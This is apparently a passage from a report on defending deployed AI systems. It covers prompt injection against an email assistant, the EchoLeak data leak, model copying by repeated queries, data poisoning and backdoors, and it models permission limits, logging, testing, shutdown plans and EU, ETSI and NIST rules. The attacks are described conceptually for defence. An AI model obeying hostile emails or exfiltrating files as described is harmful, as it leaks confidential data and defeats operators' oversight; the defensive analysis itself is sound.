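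## What an organisation can do before and after it deploys AI

### Whether to use AI for the task

An organisation can avoid some attacks by not using AI for a job. Comiter proposes a suitability test with five questions: what value the system would add, how easy it would be to attack, how much damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose by going without the system, and whether there is another way to do the job. The result can be anything from full automation to no AI, with varying amounts of human supervision in between.

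To judge how easy an attack would be, an organisation has to consider what an attacker can get without breaking in. Comiter gives the example of a military model that identifies enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the army guards its data perfectly, the enemy can build a similar data set, because it owns the aircraft. Comiter thinks this may make AI a poor choice for that task.

He does think a social network should use AI to filter extremist posts, although people will attack the filter. He argues that no other method can handle so many posts, and that at worst the filter stops working and the network is no worse off than it would have been without one. But the second point is true only if the network keeps its human moderators and they remember how to do the work. If it dismisses them once the filter is running, a successful attack leaves it worse off than before it had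 the filter.

Comiter counts the likelihood of an attack as part of the damage, but it helps to ask separately who would gain if the system failed. Raff and colleagues point out that a model used only inside a company is a less likely target than a fraud detector, whose inputs come partly from fraudsters. Attacks also tend to do more damage than a model's ordinary mistakes. Someone who gets a loan through an honest error may repay it, or a court can make them, but a fraudster may already have arranged to move the money out of the lender's reach.

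### Where the data and the model come from

Comiter recommends that an organisation ask, for each data set, whether an adversary could have manipulated the data, whether the adversary knew it was being collected, how it was prepared, and what is wrong with it or missing from it. Depending on the answers, the organisation should remove suspect data, prepare the data again or collect more.

Most buyers never see the training data and can only ask the supplier such questions. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a standard from a European telecommunications standards body, describes records they can ask for. Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. The standard also recommends recording the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody later reports that a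 web page was malicious for two days in March, a developer that followed the recommendation can check whether it copied the page on those days. The records do not keep poisoned data out.

Under the standard, an operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, add safeguards and show users the explanation. It also has to rerun evaluations on any released model it plans to use. Rerunning them could reveal a damaged model but would probably miss a backdoor, for the reasons given earlier. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded features. For example, a model that can read images gives attackers an extra way into an application that handles only text.

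Comiter wants organisations to protect data sets and model files as carefully as passwords, and not to share the data behind critical systems unless there is a good reason. He admits that this conflicts with checks for bias, which often rely on published data and models. As a compromise, he suggests letting a trusted third party do the checking.

A buyer may also have to decide whether to pay for a model trained to resist evasion. Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation, described earlier, can include the cost of training. If every error costs the same, the robust model is then worth buying only if one error costs more than

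D / (N × (Ap − z))

D is the extra cost of training and N is the number of decisions the model makes. As before, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost. Suppose a bank's model checks 10 million payments a year with 95% accuracy, 1% of the payments are attacks, and the robust version is half a percentage point less accurate. The ordinary model costs $10,000 to train and the robust one costs 100 times as much, which is the low end of Raff and colleagues' range. The robust model is then worth its extra cost if each error costs the bank more than $22, or $88 if the bank has to retrain every quarter. The real threshold is higher, because the calculation assumes that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, and adaptive attackers have usually pushed accuracy below that.

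### What the system may do by itself

An operator that can't make a model fully reliable can still limit what happens when it fails. Suppose a company's assistant reads its staff's email and sends messages for them. It receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, 0.1% of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000, typically because the assistant sends a confidential file to an outsider. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. The expected loss is

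10,000 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year

A better model or filter that halves the success rate reduces the loss to $100,000. If the company instead removes the assistant's permission to send, ten attacks a year still succeed, but they can only spoil a summary or a draft. At $500 each, they cost $5,000 a year.

The assistant also becomes less useful. If it used to send 50,000 messages a year, and staff now spend 30 seconds copying each draft into a message of their own, the copying takes about 417 hours a year and costs $25,000 at $60 an hour. The company loses any work the assistant did overnight, such as answering customers.

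As a compromise, the assistant could prepare each message and send it only after the user approves it, which takes the user five seconds. But people who approve hundreds of harmless messages stop reading them carefully. If they miss three bad messages in ten, then three of the year's ten attacks still cost $20,000 each and the other seven cost $500.

| What the assistant may do | Expected loss from attacks | Staff time | Total |
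|---|---|---|---|
| Send by itself | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Send by itself, with half the success rate | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Send after the user approves | $63,500 | $4,200 | $67,700 |
| Write drafts only | $5,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |

The table leaves out the price of the better model or filter. The ranking also depends on the number of attacks. With 1,000 hostile messages a year instead of 10,000, limiting the assistant to drafts would cost $25,500 in total, more than the $20,000 expected loss from letting it send freely. Requiring approval would be cheapest, at about $10,500.

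The $500 figure assumes that the company has closed every other way for data to leave. If the mail program loads images automatically, an assistant that can only write drafts could still leak data, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack.

An average is a poor guide when damage is rare but extreme. Suppose one successful attack in a thousand exposes every client's files and costs the company $100 million. With ten successful attacks a year, the chance of such a loss in any one year is about 1%. This risk adds $1 million to the expected annual loss, five times the original total, yet in about 99 years out of 100 the company pays none of it. The company's own records would be little help in estimating the risk, because after ten years and a hundred successful attacks there would still be about a 90% chance that it had never happened. A company that couldn't survive such a loss should prevent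 the assistant from opening all those files at once, even if the restriction doesn't seem worthwhile on average.

Successful attacks may also come in clusters. A hundred leaks on one day every ten years is the same average as ten leaks a year, but it could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

Official guidance also favours limiting authority. ETSI's standard says an AI system may have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and the risk of granting them must be assessed. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and colleagues from NIST and MITRE (2026), sets out ten principles for agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary access that the operator can revoke. A person should step in when the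 stakes rise. An agent's permissions should also be separate from its decisions, so an email that gets the model to attempt a payment doesn't give it permission to make one.

### Query limits and logs

Limiting queries slows down attackers who need many attempts. Copying the toy classifier from its labels took about 10,000 queries, so with a limit of 100 a day per account it would take about 100 days. A thief with 100 accounts could still finish in about a day, so the operator also has to make accounts hard to create or look for accounts that behave alike. ETSI's standard requires developers who offer outside access to a model to protect it against such attacks, and gives rate limits as an example.

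It can be hard to tell an attacker from a careful customer. Comiter describes a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times. That user may be looking for a way past the filter or just testing new software. An operator could slow the account down and ask the user what they are doing before blocking it.

Limits don't stop a stranger who practises on another copy and sends a single email, so the operator needs logs to find out what happened. A useful log for the mail assistant would record which emails the software gave the model, what the model tried to do, what the software allowed, and which version of the model was running. The agent shouldn't be able to alter this log, which is another NIST principle. The log will contain private correspondence, so it needs its own protection and a date for deletion.

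ETSI's standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends analysing them. A company could therefore meet the requirement and not discover a leak until a client complains months later.

### Tests by people who adapt

The same standard requires operators to test a system before deploying it. ETSI recommends using independent testers and repeating the tests after a major update. Its testing provisions don't mention adaptive attacks, so a supplier could presumably satisfy them with a stored list of old attacks. A buyer should ask for testers who know how the defences work and have time to adapt their attacks.

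The test also has to be large enough. If 300 attacks on the mail assistant all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, which would mean an expected loss of $2 million a year if the assistant can send mail by itself. The company would need to see about 3,000 attacks fail in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Even then, the result applies only if real attackers resemble the testers, so the company shouldn't grant the assistant more authority just because it passed.

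### Withdrawal and repair

ETSI's standard requires operators to write and test plans for handling incidents and recovering from them, and recommends that they be able to restore the system to a known good state. For the mail assistant, somebody must have the authority to switch it off at any hour and revoke its access to mailboxes. Staff must be able to work without it while engineers find the hostile email, delete anything it added to the assistant's memory and check what data left the company. The assistant can then return with fewer permissions, since the model will probably still have the weakness that the email exploited.

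Comiter adds that an organisation should know in advance which of its systems share data, models or tools, so that it can tell at once which ones to check if a data set turns out to be poisoned. Some response plans also have to include physical action. For example, he wants police to send officers to a defaced road sign immediately, because people can cope with a broken traffic light better than a driverless car can cope with a sign it doesn't detect.

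MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react. An operator could therefore have the software suspend an assistant's permission to send messages whenever it tries to contact 20 new addresses within an hour. An attacker could trigger this cut-off deliberately to stop the service, but that would usually do less harm than a leak.

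### Different priorities for a shop, a police force and an army

The people who attack a shop's chatbot are mostly customers who want a discount, something funny to post online or somebody else's order details. The shop should let the chatbot open only the logged-in customer's orders, and should cap refunds and limit spending. If something goes wrong, the shop can switch the chatbot off and send customers to a phone line, so it has little reason to buy expensive defences.

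Restricting the software's permissions helps less with a police camera network, because a wanted person benefits as soon as the software fails to recognise them. The police should first measure how often it misses people, for example by sending disguised volunteers past the working cameras at unannounced times. An officer also needs to check each match before stopping anyone. This check protects innocent people but doesn't find anyone the software missed, so the force has to keep its other ways of finding people.

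Query limits do little to protect a targeting aid, since an enemy may capture a copy and query it freely. For the reasons in the previous section, the army's priorities are to protect the model and its data, update the model quickly, and require evidence from a different kind of sensor before anyone fires. Soldiers also need to practise working without the aid.

### One supplier or several

A large shared supplier can afford security specialists that ten separate hospitals can't. Suppose ten hospitals with their own suppliers each face a 5% chance of a serious compromise in a year, and that one shared supplier would reduce this to 1%. The average number of hospitals compromised falls from 0.5 a year to 0.1, but there is a 1% chance that all ten are compromised at once. Sharing is still better unless compromising all ten at once does more than 50 times the damage of compromising one. That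 could happen if the hospitals rely on each other to take patients in an emergency. The 1% may also be too low, because attackers have more to gain from a supplier that serves ten hospitals.

A second supplier can make a single organisation safer or less safe, depending on how it uses the two. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each of two models. If either model can send a message on its own, the attacker needs only one to fail, and the risk is nearly 2%. If a message is sent only when it passes both models, and the models fail independently, the risk is 0.01%. Their failures won't be fully independent, though. Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks worked on other models in 12% of trials, which would make the risk about 0.12%.

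A backup supplier adds little exposure until it is needed, but the organisation has to pay for it and test it. ETSI's standard also requires operators to assess each external provider they work with, including the backup. The organisation should ask both suppliers which base model they use, because two products with different names may be built on the same one.

### Which rules bind whom

Comiter modelled his compliance programme on the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. He wanted it to be compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies that sell AI to the government and for high-risk private uses such as content filters and self-driving cars. It would be optional for everyone else. After an attack, regulators would be more lenient with an organisation that had made an honest attempt at the suitability test.

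The nearest legal equivalent is Article 15 of the EU AI Act. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protection must suit the risks and circumstances and, where appropriate, cover poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This duty falls mainly on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. But ETSI notes that an organisation that buys a system and changes it can become a provider itself.

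Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review lists employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses.

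The rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore avoid the rules by leaving an old system alone, which gives it a reason not to make a major security improvement.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., also found shortcomings in Article 15 and a gap between its legal terms and those of machine learning research. Until the standards are ready, a company can't be sure how much resistance to attack will satisfy the law. Most mail assistants and shop chatbots aren't high-risk under the Act. The Act also doesn't cover purely military systems, although Comiter considered them among the most important.

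The other documents are mostly advice, and so is the 2025 US guidance on data security mentioned earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) led the work on that guidance, and the cybersecurity agency CISA co-wrote it. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the ETSI standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on earlier British and American guidelines.

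NIST is still working on much of its guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to language-model assistants, predictive models and agents. (An executive order of September 2026 has US agencies say "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".) In November 2026 NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks by Maia Hamin, with the same title as the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft defines common terms but does not set requirements.

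| Document | Status in late 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK code of practice | Published, voluntary | Nobody |
| ETSI standard | Published, voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract or another law requires it |
| NIST overlays for AI systems and agents | In development | Nobody yet |
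| NIST principles for agent identity | Published as a starting point | Nobody |
| NSA-led data-security guidance | Published advice | Nobody |

A buyer can make the voluntary documents binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. The ETSI standard suits this best because it sets separate duties for developers and operators. It also comes closest to Comiter's suitability test, since anyone deciding whether to create an AI system must record the problem they want to solve, the security risks and how they plan to reduce them. But it doesn't require them to consider whether the organisation could solve the problem without AI, which may be the most useful of Comiter's questions.

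### How prepared organisations are

Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which 6 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Even if the companies had been a random sample, the true share could have been from about 8% to 41%. Raff and colleagues also cite studies from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that most practitioners were completely unfamiliar with attacks on machine learning. All three studies predate the spread of assistants that can read a company's mail and act on it.

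The 2020 question is also a poor measure of preparedness. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't build robust models, so a company with no staff to build them may have made a sensible choice. A more useful measure would be how many companies have limited what their AI systems can do, or have ever practised switching one off.

Some of the difficulty isn't the operators' fault. Biometric Update reports that NIST itself says current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten of its principles for agents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is still planning how to extend its main incident-response guidance to AI. An organisation that deploys an agent in late 2026 therefore has to write part of its own emergency plan and can't assume its supplier has written the rest.
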